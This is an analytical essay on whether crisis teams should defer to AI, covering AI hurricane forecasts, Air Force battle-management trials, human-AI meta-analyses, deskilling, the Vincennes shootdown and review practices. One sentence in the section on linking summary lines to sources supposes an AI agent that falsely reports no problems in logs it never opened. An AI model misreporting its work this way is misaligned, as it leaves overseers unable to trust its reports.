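Hurricane forecasting provides some of the best evidence that a machine can read a situation better than experts, because forecasts can be checked against what the storm did. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model forecasts three days ahead about as well as earlier models did two days ahead. Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026) compares that model with the center's official forecasts for the season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30 per cent at five days, and predicted their strength about as well.

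The center's forecasters consult AI models before they issue the official forecast. On storm paths, then, experts with AI help did worse than one AI model by itself. This result covers only part of one season and a limited number of storms, but it counts against the assumption that expert review must improve a machine's answer.

Forecasting a storm's path also answers a narrow question that somebody has already posed. Emergency managers have to work out which questions to ask, and they could not learn from a perfect forecast of the path that water was rising behind a levee.

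The US Air Force has run tests that look more like a command team at work. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, software developers spend two weeks building AI tools with battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces from a control room. The second sprint, in July 2025, involved choosing a weapon for a target. The third, in September, involved planning whole courses of action, such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a Navy vessel that was adrift.

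The best-known figures come from the third sprint. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that AI tools produced plans up to 90 per cent faster than traditional methods. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 97 per cent for the best AI tool.

Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* makes clear that the Air Force, which ran the experiment and wants the technology, also judged the plans. Neither account explains what made a plan "viable" or whether the judges knew which plans came from software. The comparison is also between the best tool and people in general. Seven development teams took part, and the Air Force did not publish the other tools' scores alongside the winner's. Publishing only the best score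 from seven human crews would also have made people look better.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave Breaking Defense several more reasons for caution. The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the participants' normal training and put the participants under stress. The people and the software all received about 20 pages of briefing documents, but only the people forgot parts of them. The company behind the 97 per cent figure had reworked every spreadsheet and translated the written passages so that its tool could process them. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

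The earlier sprint produced less impressive accuracy figures. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". For one company, about 70 per cent of recommendations were valid, and a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent. The speed figures vary widely. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude said the software took about eight seconds and people took 16 minutes, which makes the software 120 times as fast. It produced ten options to their three. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Ohlund said the software was 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many solutions. The two officers may have been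 counting different things, but these numbers are best treated as rough.

The order of the runs is also a problem. ExecutiveGov describes a DASH experiment in which battle managers worked through a scenario with their usual tools, then did a similar one with the prototype software. Anything they learned in the first run would make the software look more effective than it was.

Experiments in 2026 have been more ambitious but produced less public evidence on quality. In May the Air Force chained three AI tools together. One identified what was out there, another matched it with available forces, and the third generated plans. A battle manager told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*) that his team could finish five or six taskings in the time it had needed for one a week earlier. Analysis of the data was still under way. Henley's *DAF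 accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* describes a further sprint that summer but gives no accuracy figures. In that article, Ohlund says future experiments will present ambiguous problems with no perfect answer.

Those experiments would be more relevant. In the third sprint, both the people and the software started from a briefing that gave them what they needed to know about weapons and the commander's aims, so they were planning within a situation that somebody else had defined. Dodge's men did not understand the fire, and a longer list of plans would not have helped them understand it.

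The first premise is already true for some well-defined questions with plenty of past cases to learn from. It will probably become true for more of them, because the 2025 tools were two-week prototypes and AI has improved a great deal since. These results provide little evidence either way on whether it holds for the broader job of deciding what a confusing set of reports means.

### A crisis that resembles the test

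Even an excellent score depends on the test conditions. In Claude's example from the second DASH sprint, the software's plan matched an infrared-guided weapon to a target without accounting for the weather, although cloud can blind such a weapon. In the third sprint, the organisers still could not build weather fully into the simulation, so they introduced its effects manually, for instance by declaring an airfield closed. The 97 per cent score is therefore only weak evidence of how the software would perform during thunderstorms.

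Missing data is a problem for machines because their output often looks the same without it, as the map on the *Royal Majesty* did. In the flood town, a model that relies on the jammed gauge will report that the river has stopped rising, unless someone has designed the model to check the gauge against other reports.

Events more extreme than anything in the training data are another problem. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed category 3 to 5 hurricanes from an AI weather model's training data. The model then failed to forecast category 5 storms and consistently underestimated them, which is dangerous because people would prepare for a weaker storm. But when the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean, the model could still forecast them there because it had learned from similar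 storms elsewhere.

This last result supports deferring. The four people in the flood town may never have seen muddy water behind a levee, but engineers have described it many times, and a language model has probably been trained on their descriptions. For a crisis that is rare locally but well documented elsewhere, the machine may draw on more relevant cases than the team can.

People also do badly when events are unfamiliar. The DASH participants, working outside their training, produced viable plans less than half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a study by Liu and colleagues in which people working with an AI did no better than the AI alone on three difficult tasks, even though the cases were unlike those the AI had learned from. So the failure of the second premise is not in itself a reason to prefer the team's judgement. The machine's accuracy is unknown in such cases,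 but the team's may be just as uncertain.

Unlike most summarising software, a team can go and get missing information, for example by sending someone to the levee with a torch. That is a good reason to keep people investigating in unfamiliar conditions, even if the machine would interpret the same twelve reports better than they would.

An average score can hide this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software handles 1,000 incidents and is right in 96 per cent of the 980 ordinary ones and 40 per cent of the 20 strange ones. Its overall accuracy is about 95 per cent, and removing the strange incidents from the test would raise that by only about one point. An emergency manager who bought the software because of its score would not know that it was usually wrong in the strange incidents, which matter most.

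### Catching the exceptions

The usual answer is to keep a person in charge who can overrule the machine. Whether this helps depends on three numbers. Let *a* be the machine's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the team catches and corrects, and *f* the share of its correct answers that the team wrongly overrides. After the team's review, the share of correct answers is

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

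The team gains (1 − *a*)*c* by correcting errors and loses *af* by spoiling correct answers. Overriding therefore helps only when

(1 − *a*)*c* > *af*

Suppose the team corrects 40 per cent of the machine's errors and wrongly changes 5 per cent of its correct answers (*c* = 0.4, *f* = 0.05). If the machine gets 90 answers in 100 right, the team corrects four of the ten errors but makes 4.5 of the 90 correct answers wrong, so accuracy falls from 90 to 89.5 per cent. If the machine gets only 60 right, the team corrects 16 answers and makes three wrong, so accuracy rises to 73 per cent. With the same rates of correction and error, the team improves accuracy only when the machine's own accuracy is below *c*/(*c* + *f*), or about 89 per cent.

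*On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2023) stresses that researchers should report both how people rely on an AI and how accurate they are. Suppose training persuaded the team to accept everything from a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time, and the team's accuracy rose from 89.5 to 90 per cent. Judged by accuracy alone, the training would look like a small success, even though the team would have stopped catching errors altogether.

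The rule also treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are in a crisis. If the software wrongly tells the care home to stay put, 40 residents may be in the building when the levee fails. If the team overrides a correct "stay put", the residents are moved unnecessarily and have a miserable and somewhat risky night. With the 90 per cent machine, review becomes worthwhile once leaving an error uncorrected does about an eighth more harm than overriding a correct answer. Here the difference is surely far larger. But if the software had correctly advised evacuation, overriding it would be the more harmful mistake, so weighing the harms doesn't always favour more human intervention.

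#### What combinations achieve on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* expresses the difference between two averages as a multiple of the spread in scores.

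The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One of the experiments the paper discusses used the same design for several tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
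| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the birds, the AI was wrong 27 per cent of the time and people raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, so they must have corrected at least 63 per cent of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. With the hotel reviews, people knew too little to tell a bad answer from a good one. This is a problem for the argument for deferring, which depends on the team catching the exceptions when the machine is better than the team at interpreting the situation.

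*Confirmation bias* notes that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at the studies from 2022 and 2023, which gave some hope that the problem was fading. Their newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI and draws on 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. It again found that people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35).

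The newer figure is less certain than the number of papers suggests. Only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, and AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, with small checks by the researchers. Results also varied widely from one experiment to another. Still, two largely separate sets of studies had results in the same direction.

"The better of the two" is also a demanding standard, because an experimenter can tell afterwards whether the person or the AI did better, but the four people in the flood town have to choose beforehand. If they don't know whether to trust their own judgment or the AI's, a combination that reliably beats people alone may be a sensible choice, even though it does worse than whichever turns out to be better.

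How people and AI divide the work seems to matter. In the 2026 analysis, human-AI combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although this is a correlation. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people who worked interactively with an AI improved by 16 to 24 percentage points on average, and gained even on problems that the AI could not solve alone. In a second set of data, where the AI only gave advice, people gained nothing when the advice was wrong. An alert or a situation report is also one-way advice. A team could question a language model instead, if it had time.

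#### Groups as reviewers

Most of those experiments tested individuals, but teams don't necessarily catch more errors. In the reoffending experiment by Chiang and colleagues, groups followed the AI more than individuals did. When the AI was wrong, individuals gave the right answer 47 per cent of the time and groups 32 per cent. When the AI was right, individuals went against it 37 per cent of the time and groups 24 per cent.

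Someone who overrode the AI at random would reject its wrong answers and its correct ones at the same rate. The two rates differed by ten percentage points for individuals and eight for groups. Neither was much better than random at knowing when to disagree, and the main difference was that groups disagreed less often. The task was a hard test of judgement, because the AI was right only about 57 per cent of the time and nobody can predict strangers' behaviour well. Groups did have the advantage of a smaller racial gap in accuracy. Individuals were 14 points less accurate about Black defendants than about white ones, while the gap for groups was under two points.

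A virtual-reality experiment put reviewers under more pressure. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, had 17 people watch a landscape from a simulated drone and decide within two and a half seconds whether each object on the ground was a target. A marker over the object turned red if the AI classified it as a target and blue if not. The participants knew that the AI could be wrong. In the harder condition, the scene was nearly dark.

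The participants answered individually, and the researchers later pooled their answers in every possible combination of two, four, six or eight people. In the dark, the majority answer among eight people was right 99 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 42.6 per cent of the time when it was wrong, which is worse than tossing a coin. Baker and colleagues call this a catastrophic failure, in which a misleading AI causes pooling to reduce accuracy instead of improving it.

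The override rule gives a more favourable result. Across all the trials in the dark, the eight-person majority was right 89 per cent of the time. Together with the other two figures, this implies that the AI was right about 83 per cent of the time, so the pooled team was more accurate than the AI, even though the AI was misleading it.

| Reviewers | Machine's accuracy (*a*) | Errors caught (*c*) | Correct answers spoiled (*f*) | Accuracy after review |
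|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, individuals | 57% | 47% | 37% | 55% |
| Reoffending, groups | 57% | 32% | 24% | 58% |
| Drone, individuals | about 83% | 44% | about 7% | 84% |
| Drone, eight people pooled | about 83% | 43% | 1% | 89% |

When eight people's answers were pooled, they almost never overturned a correct answer from the AI, because individual slips cancelled out. Pooling did not help them catch more of the AI's errors, since the AI had misled most of them in the same way. At these rates, a pooled team would improve the accuracy of any machine that was less than about 98 per cent accurate. It would do so mainly because it rarely overruled correct answers, and it would still miss more than half of the machine's errors.

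The experiment has considerable limits. Its more than 11 million simulated team decisions all come from the same 17 people. Real team members would also talk, which might help them catch an error or spread it. The researchers mainly studied the participants' brain activity. When the AI was wrong, software that pooled brain readings taken before people answered was right 68 per cent of the time, which suggests that some people had registered what they saw but followed the marker anyway.

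A follow-up, *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), varied when the AI gave its answer. Pooled teams of eight were right 74 per cent of the time when a wrong cue appeared at once, and every time when it came about a second or more later. This fits the trauma experiment, where clinicians who had already chosen an answer mostly kept it. But the slow AI was also more accurate, at 90 per cent against 78, so the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from that of reliability. The perfect score is also based on few cases, since an AI that is right in 90 per cent of 150 trials makes only about 15 errors.

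In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), Lu, Wang and Yin found that people who always saw a second opinion beside the AI's recommendation followed fewer of its errors but also rejected more of its correct answers, so *c* and *f* in the rule both rose. When people could choose whether to ask for a second opinion, they sometimes caught more errors without rejecting more correct answers.

#### Reviewing only the strange cases

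That result suggests reviewing more selectively. Suppose the software handles 980 ordinary incidents and 20 strange ones, and the team catches 40 per cent of its errors but spoils 5 per cent of its correct answers. If the team reviews everything, it gains about four correct answers among the strange incidents and loses a net 31 among the ordinary ones. If it reviews only the strange incidents, it keeps the gain of four and avoids the loss of 31.

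The defender of outsourcing can readily accept this, since the team would still defer 98 per cent of the time. But the team first has to recognise which incidents are strange, and it may be relying on the machine's summary to do so. A team that saw the volunteer's report only as "surface water, minor" would have treated the night as an ordinary flood and never begun a review. The team also has less experience of strange incidents, so it may catch fewer errors in them than in ordinary ones.

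### When the machine fails

The last premise is about what the team can do without a machine, when it needs abilities it may not have used for months.

Some abilities fade more than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots, even those who said they rarely practised, could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft fairly well by hand. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

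The pilots struggled with skills similar to those a crew needs for sensemaking. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers could steer well, but they did not work out where they were. The study did not follow the same pilots over time, though, so it can't show that their skills had declined. The co-pilots on Air France 447 had never practised flying by hand at high altitude, so they lacked that skill rather than having lost it.

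Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors then used the AI in only some examinations, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. In these examinations, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before the introduction and 22.4 per cent after. The doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

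A fall of six points is large enough to matter to patients, but the study was observational, and AI may not have caused all of it. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients in the later period, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before. Something besides a loss of unaided skill may therefore have changed. Three months is also a short time to lose an ability built up over years. The doctors may have become less attentive while waiting for the software to mark something, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

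Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, lists gradual deskilling among the reasons people and AI together make worse decisions than AI alone. Deskilling seems unlikely to explain much of the result in the meta-analyses, since participants in such experiments usually don't use the AI long enough to lose a skill. If it happens, it would add to the losses those experiments measured.

A defender of outsourcing can accept that skills fade and still recommend it. Suppose a team is right 70 per cent of the time if it never uses the machine. With the machine it is right 90 per cent of the time, but disuse lowers its unaided accuracy to 60 per cent. On these invented numbers, using the machine makes the team more accurate overall unless the machine is unavailable in more than two-thirds of incidents. People have given up many other skills on similar terms. For example, few drivers can start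 a car with a hand crank because few now need to.

This is a strong reply when failures are scattered at random, but in a disaster they tend to coincide with the hardest decisions. The calculation also assumes that the team can reach its 60 per cent straight away. A team that loses its software during a flood has to work out what is happening from reports it has not been reading, while people wait for instructions. Regular practice without AI might preserve some of the skill, but the team would still have no picture of the current flood.

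Fading skill also weakens the team's ability to catch exceptions while the machine is running. Casner's pilots had trouble recognising a failed instrument, which is one way of catching a machine's error. Suppose a team catches 40 per cent of the machine's errors and spoils 5 per cent of its correct answers. Its review helps until the machine is about 89 per cent accurate. If disuse halved the share of errors caught to 20 per cent, and the team still spoiled 5 per cent of correct answers, that threshold would fall to 80 per cent. With a machine that is right 85 per cent of the time, the team's review would then make the answers worse instead of improving them.

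## Arrangements that keep the team interpreting

If a team's review makes the machine's answers worse, the team could stop reviewing them or find a better way to review them. The US Navy began the earliest large programme to look for a better way after one of its warships shot down an airliner.

### The *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. It carried Aegis, the most sophisticated naval radar and anti-aircraft missile system of its day. Four minutes after the ship opened fire, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that fighter jets also used. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018) traces how the crew came to mistake the airliner for an F-14 fighter.

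An operator picked up a military identification signal, probably from an F-14 on the ground, and attributed it to the airliner. The airliner was sending a civilian signal, but the crew knew that Iranian military aircraft sent both kinds. A sailor checked the timetable but missed the flight, partly because the room was dark, the flight was 27 minutes late and the two airports were in different time zones.

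The captain, William Rogers, then asked what the contact was doing, using its computer track number, 4474. He was told that 4474 was descending at 450 knots. This was true, but by then the computer had reassigned that number to a US Navy jet over the Gulf of Oman. The airliner was now 4131, and the ship's own radar showed it climbing. Rogers fired two missiles, which killed all 290 people aboard. In the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff says that Rogers thought he needed clear evidence that the aircraft had not come to join the fight, and never received it. Rogers apparently wanted proof that it was harmless, which a busy crew with a wrong frame was unlikely to find.

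Commander David Carlson, on the frigate USS *Sides*, had also heard that the contact was an F-14. He saw that it was climbing steadily, gave off no F-14 radar emissions, and did not react when he pointed his missile radar at it. He concluded that it was an airliner but kept this to himself because he assumed that Aegis gave the *Vincennes* a better picture than his own.

The Navy's investigation found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had. Some officers thought his aggressiveness had put him in that position, so a better display might not have prevented the attack.

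### The Navy's evidence panel

The Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, explain that the programme also responded to the opposite mistake. The commander of another ship, USS *Stark*, had judged an approaching aircraft harmless, and members of his crew died in the attack that followed, so a display that only made officers slower to shoot would not have been enough.

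An officer with complete data would use about a dozen variables to judge an aircraft, and many of them fit more than one explanation. Aircraft above 20,000 feet are generally no threat and those below 10,000 feet are more suspicious, but many fly between those altitudes. In early TADMUS tests, experienced teams made much the same errors as the crew of the *Vincennes* had. They confused track numbers, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and kept their first assessment of a threat whatever they learned later.

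*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes a prototype display that the programme built and reports a test of it. One panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of a radar track, what was unknown, and what an officer had to assume to accept the assessment. The panel might have looked like this for Flight 655.

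| Assessment: hostile F-14 | |
|---|---|
| Evidence for | Took off from an airfield with fighters; military signal; no reply to warnings |
| Evidence against | Climbing; civilian signal; inside a published air corridor |
| Assumptions | The military signal came from this aircraft |

The assumption is probably the most useful line because it shows the officer what to check. The panel alone would not have corrected the track number mix-up, but an officer who called up 4474 on the display might have noticed that track was in the wrong place.

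Eight expert Navy teams each ran four simulated missions, two with their usual equipment and two with the prototype added. With the prototype, they identified more of the critical contacts early and midway through a mission, but not late, when the contacts may have become obvious anyway. They were also more likely to defend the ship in time against imminent threats, and they spent less time asking one another for basic data.

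Morrison and colleagues lacked the resources to test each part of the display separately, so the result can't be credited to the evidence panel. The officers mostly looked at the parts that gave a quick view of one aircraft. They said the panel helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time to read it. The measures also suit the *Stark*'s problem, which was defending the ship in time, better than that of the *Vincennes*, which was avoiding an attack on an airliner.

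### High-reliability organising

High-reliability organising means running a dangerous operation so that people find and deal with small failures before they grow. The idea came out of a dispute about whether accidents are avoidable. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that they are inevitable in any sufficiently complex system. Other researchers then studied nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and electricity grids to find out how some organisations avoided them. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a definition of such organisations as ones that run highly hazardous systems "at high capacity with very low risk".

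In 1999 Weick and two colleagues summarised what these organisations have in common.

- They are preoccupied with failure. They study near misses, and they take a long spell without trouble as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough.
- They are reluctant to simplify. They employ people with different backgrounds, who will interpret the same event differently.
- They are sensitive to operations. A small group always knows in detail what is happening and checks whether known causes explain it.
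- They are committed to resilience, so teams practise improvising when something surprises them.
- They leave their structure loose. Anyone can raise an alarm and stop work, and news of an anomaly goes to everybody who might understand it.

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich applied this list to AI. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) argues that powerful technology magnifies human mistakes and that a human organisation deploys every AI system, so in high-risk work the people and the AI together have to function as a high-reliability organisation. He cites a report that the Navy adopted such practices on its Aegis cruisers after the *Vincennes*. He wants AI systems to monitor their own behaviour and their surroundings for anomalies, to combine different models so that one model's error does less damage, and to identify who should handle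 each problem.

He also argues that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation can't be made reliable. At 15 public events, face recognition helped police in South Wales catch 234 wanted people but also raised 2,451 false alarms. A control room could have someone check every alarm, but that wouldn't be possible for an officer with the same software in a body camera, facing a person who may be armed.

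This rule works well for body cameras because the police can do without them. It is harder to apply to an emergency management office with one employee. Such an office can hardly become a high-reliability organisation, but without the software it may have to guess. Limiting the software there to tasks such as sorting and translating would probably be better than forbidding it.

Dietterich's most doubtful proposal is that AI should monitor the team for overconfidence, complacency and similar faults, and have the power to halt operations when it finds them. That power would be less useful in a flood, which nobody can halt, than on an aircraft carrier, which can often stop launching aircraft. The AI would also be interpreting the team, and it might mistake a lone dissenter who was right for someone being stubborn. His paper is a short argument without an experiment. The research behind it studied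 organisations chosen because they had few accidents, which makes it hard to tell which of their habits prevented accidents.

Most of the remedies below turn one of these habits into something a team can do in a live incident.

### Stating a reading before seeing the AI's

In *Collective Sensemaking in Generative AI Contexts*, Hussain and Sveen (2026) studied how teams judge generative AI output together. The teams experimented repeatedly with the AI, used rough cues to quality, asked whether the output was plausible, and refined their judgement afterwards. Members negotiated the judgement among themselves. In a crisis, teams have little time for repeated experiments, and refining a judgement afterwards may be too late. That leaves plausibility and rough cues, but a fluent summary can satisfy both and still be wrong.

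Before anyone opens the AI's summary, each member could write one sentence on what is happening and one on what would change their mind. The leader then reads these out. This takes a minute or two and mainly helps the team revise a wrong explanation, because everyone can see at once where a member disagrees with the AI. Writing also keeps the most senior person from setting everyone else's answer.

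Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022), in *Sensible AI*, give a theoretical reason to expect this to work. People make sense of things by looking back on them, so when an explanation arrives first, they can easily build a story that agrees with it. In one example, software highlights the parts of a chest X-ray behind its COVID-19 prediction, but it relied partly on markings showing how the image was taken. A radiologist who had first thought about which parts should matter would be more likely to notice that something was wrong. Kaur and colleagues suggest that every member of a care team should first review a diagnosis individually, but they did not test this.

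People may get attached to what they wrote. In the trauma experiment, clinicians who had already chosen a wrong answer mostly kept it when the AI correctly disagreed. Asking people what would change their minds may help a little. So may Deliberative AI, a design in which the person and the AI both state a view and then discuss where they differ. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) describes this design but notes that most studies of this kind used simple or generic tasks.

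Some warnings shouldn't wait for a writing exercise. If the software detects that a crew's escape route is closing, it should tell them immediately.

### Keeping one member on the raw reports

Carlson, on the *Sides*, was in roughly the position that this remedy would deliberately create. He had his own instruments, noticed what did not fit the label "F-14", and was right. But nobody had made him responsible for reporting a different reading, and he deferred to a machine he thought was better.

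So the reader needs a fixed turn to speak as well as access to the reports. The leader could ask, for example every ten minutes, "Which report fits the summary worst?" That question is easier to answer than "Do you disagree?" because the reader doesn't need a rival theory. Asking it regularly also makes it normal to mention something odd, which would have helped the lookouts on the *Royal Majesty*.

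Having one person read the raw reports protects the team's ability to notice things for itself and delays nobody, but it takes up a quarter of a four-person team. At ten seconds each, that person can read 360 reports an hour. If 1,200 arrive in an hour and the software drops 400 of them, the reader can't check everything but could look at nine in ten of the dropped ones. That is a good use of the hour if the team is mostly worried about the filter, but it would miss reports that the software kept and labelled wrongly, so the reader should probably sample some of the kept reports too.

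The earlier calculation supports having such a reader if the reader and the machine miss different things, but its numbers were invented, and the *Sides* case is a single incident. Together they justify trying the arrangement in an exercise, but they are not a test of it on teams.

### Asking for rival explanations and what would refute them

A team can ask a language model for two or three explanations of the same reports, the reports that count against each, and an observation that would rule each one out. The observations matter most because they tell the team what to check, for example by shining a torch at the foot of the levee. An explanation is of little use if nobody can check it before the decision is due.

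Asking takes under a minute, but checking can take much longer and requires someone who is free to go. The remedy makes it easier to revise an interpretation, because the team already has a second frame and doesn't need to invent one under pressure.

TADMUS's evidence panel was an early version of this, but its designers assumed a short, fixed list of conclusions, such as threat or non-threat. A language model can suggest an explanation that no designer thought of. It can also add weak explanations, and a team could then drift between them, as some of the anaesthesia trainees did. Asking the model for no more than three explanations and setting a time to choose one would limit this.

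*Envisioning Sensemaking in Multi-Human, Multi-Agent Collaborative Knowledge Work* (Guan and Rieh, 2026) proposes a shared workspace in which software keeps competing explanations separate, each with its author and evidence, until people decide between them. Neither this design nor Comes's proposal to keep several readings open has been tested. The paper's example is a group of financial analysts, who have more time to decide than a fire commander does.

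A related study, *Beyond Recommender* (2024), compared an AI that recommended an answer with an "analyzer" that supported the decision without recommending one. When the AI performed poorly, people using the analyzer were less likely to follow bad advice or ignore good advice than people using the recommender. When the AI performed well, people using the analyzer were more likely to ignore good advice. The analyzer is therefore the better choice when the AI performs poorly, but a team in an unfamiliar crisis may not know how well its AI is performing.

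### A language model as devil's advocate

A devil's advocate argues against the favoured view to test it. People often do this badly because they don't believe what they are saying and worry that colleagues will resent them. That worry doesn't apply to a language model, which has no standing in the group to lose.

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tried this with 350 online workers in 120 groups of two or three. As in the earlier experiment on groups, they predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Each person made a prediction alone, saw an AI model's recommendation, discussed the case and made a final prediction. The devil's advocate, which ran on GPT-3.5, argued against either the AI's recommendation or the group's majority. It either posted three short criticisms at the start of the discussion or joined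 in throughout.

Only the version that argued against the AI and kept responding made groups significantly more accurate than groups with no advocate. The gain was about a seventh of a standard deviation (p = 0.047). Chiang and colleagues compared four versions on three outcomes, so one result this close to the usual threshold could easily be chance. None of the versions significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong advice, the effect one would most want from a devil's advocate.

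The gain also came mainly in cases like those the recommending model was trained on. Chiang and colleagues had deliberately left some kinds of defendant out of the training data, and the model was right about only 37.5 per cent of those defendants in the experiment. The advocate made no reliable difference in these cases. It had the model's recommendation but no information about the model's training, so it had no particular basis for objecting more strongly where the model was weak.

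Members of the more accurate groups thought they had done worse. They rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups without an advocate. They also wrote about 200 more words, which would take over a minute to say aloud. Some people stopped paying attention when the advocate repeated itself, including one who wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own."

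Everyone in that experiment predicted alone first, including the groups without an advocate, so it can't show whether stating a view first helps.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) added differences in rank in a later experiment, *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*. They put 96 people into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors believed they were deciding whether the junior would get a bonus. The instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bold one. Each group made one decision without AI and one with it. In some groups, the AI only posted its own counterarguments. In the others, the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own, so that the seniors could not tell whether an objection came from the junior or the AI.

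| Juniors' average | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety (1 to 7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised (1 to 7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The relay was supposed to increase psychological safety, which here means feeling free to disagree, but it made juniors feel less safe. They watched seniors dismiss the juniors' arguments and could not defend them without revealing that the arguments were theirs. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." When the AI made only its own arguments, juniors felt less marginalised and were more satisfied with the decision.

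Only about a dozen juniors used each version, and the increase in typing was not significant under a stricter statistical test. The decisions also had no right answer, so the experiment measured how people felt, not whether they chose better. Groups sided with the seniors about 80 per cent of the time. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) reports similarly mixed results. One junior was glad that "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion", while another thought the AI wasn't worth the effort if the outcome was going to be the same.

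In an operations centre, the model could present its own counterargument, which may make it easier for a junior officer to speak next. It should not raise that officer's doubts for them. Doing this once, before an order that is hard to reverse, would take a few minutes at most. In *Beyond Recommender*, a devil's advocate led people to follow less bad advice but also to ignore more good advice, which is a reason not to use one all the time.

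### Linking each line to its source

A team can check the important lines of a summary in seconds if every line links to the report behind it. In the TADMUS design, officers could call up the raw data for any contact, a feature they had asked for because they wanted to see the data before deciding to fire. Moving the cursor over an item showed much of what a full report from the specialist operator would have contained, without anyone having to interrupt the operator. *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, describes the design in more detail.

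Links are especially good at exposing a true report attached to the wrong thing. If the word "descending" had been linked to its source, Rogers would have found that it described a Navy jet over another stretch of water. A line without a link is also informative, because an AI agent that falsely reports no problems in logs it never opened would have nothing to link to, unless it made up the link too.

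Links from the summary to its source reports help the team keep noticing what those reports say, but they don't help with reports the summary leaves out, such as the one about the wet lawn. A list of the omitted reports at the bottom of the same screen would help.

People also have to open the links. A team could require someone to open the sources for any line an order depends on, which would take perhaps half a minute per order. TADMUS tested giving teams access to raw data, but only as part of the whole display. Guan and Rieh list tracing claims to their evidence as a design principle, but they did not test it.

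### Showing patterns instead of instructions

Hutchins and colleagues distinguish a command display, which shows people what to do, from a status display, which shows what is known about the situation. A careful officer given only a command has to work out the reasons for it before obeying. Hutchins and colleagues cite research in which status displays helped people understand a system's state more accurately.

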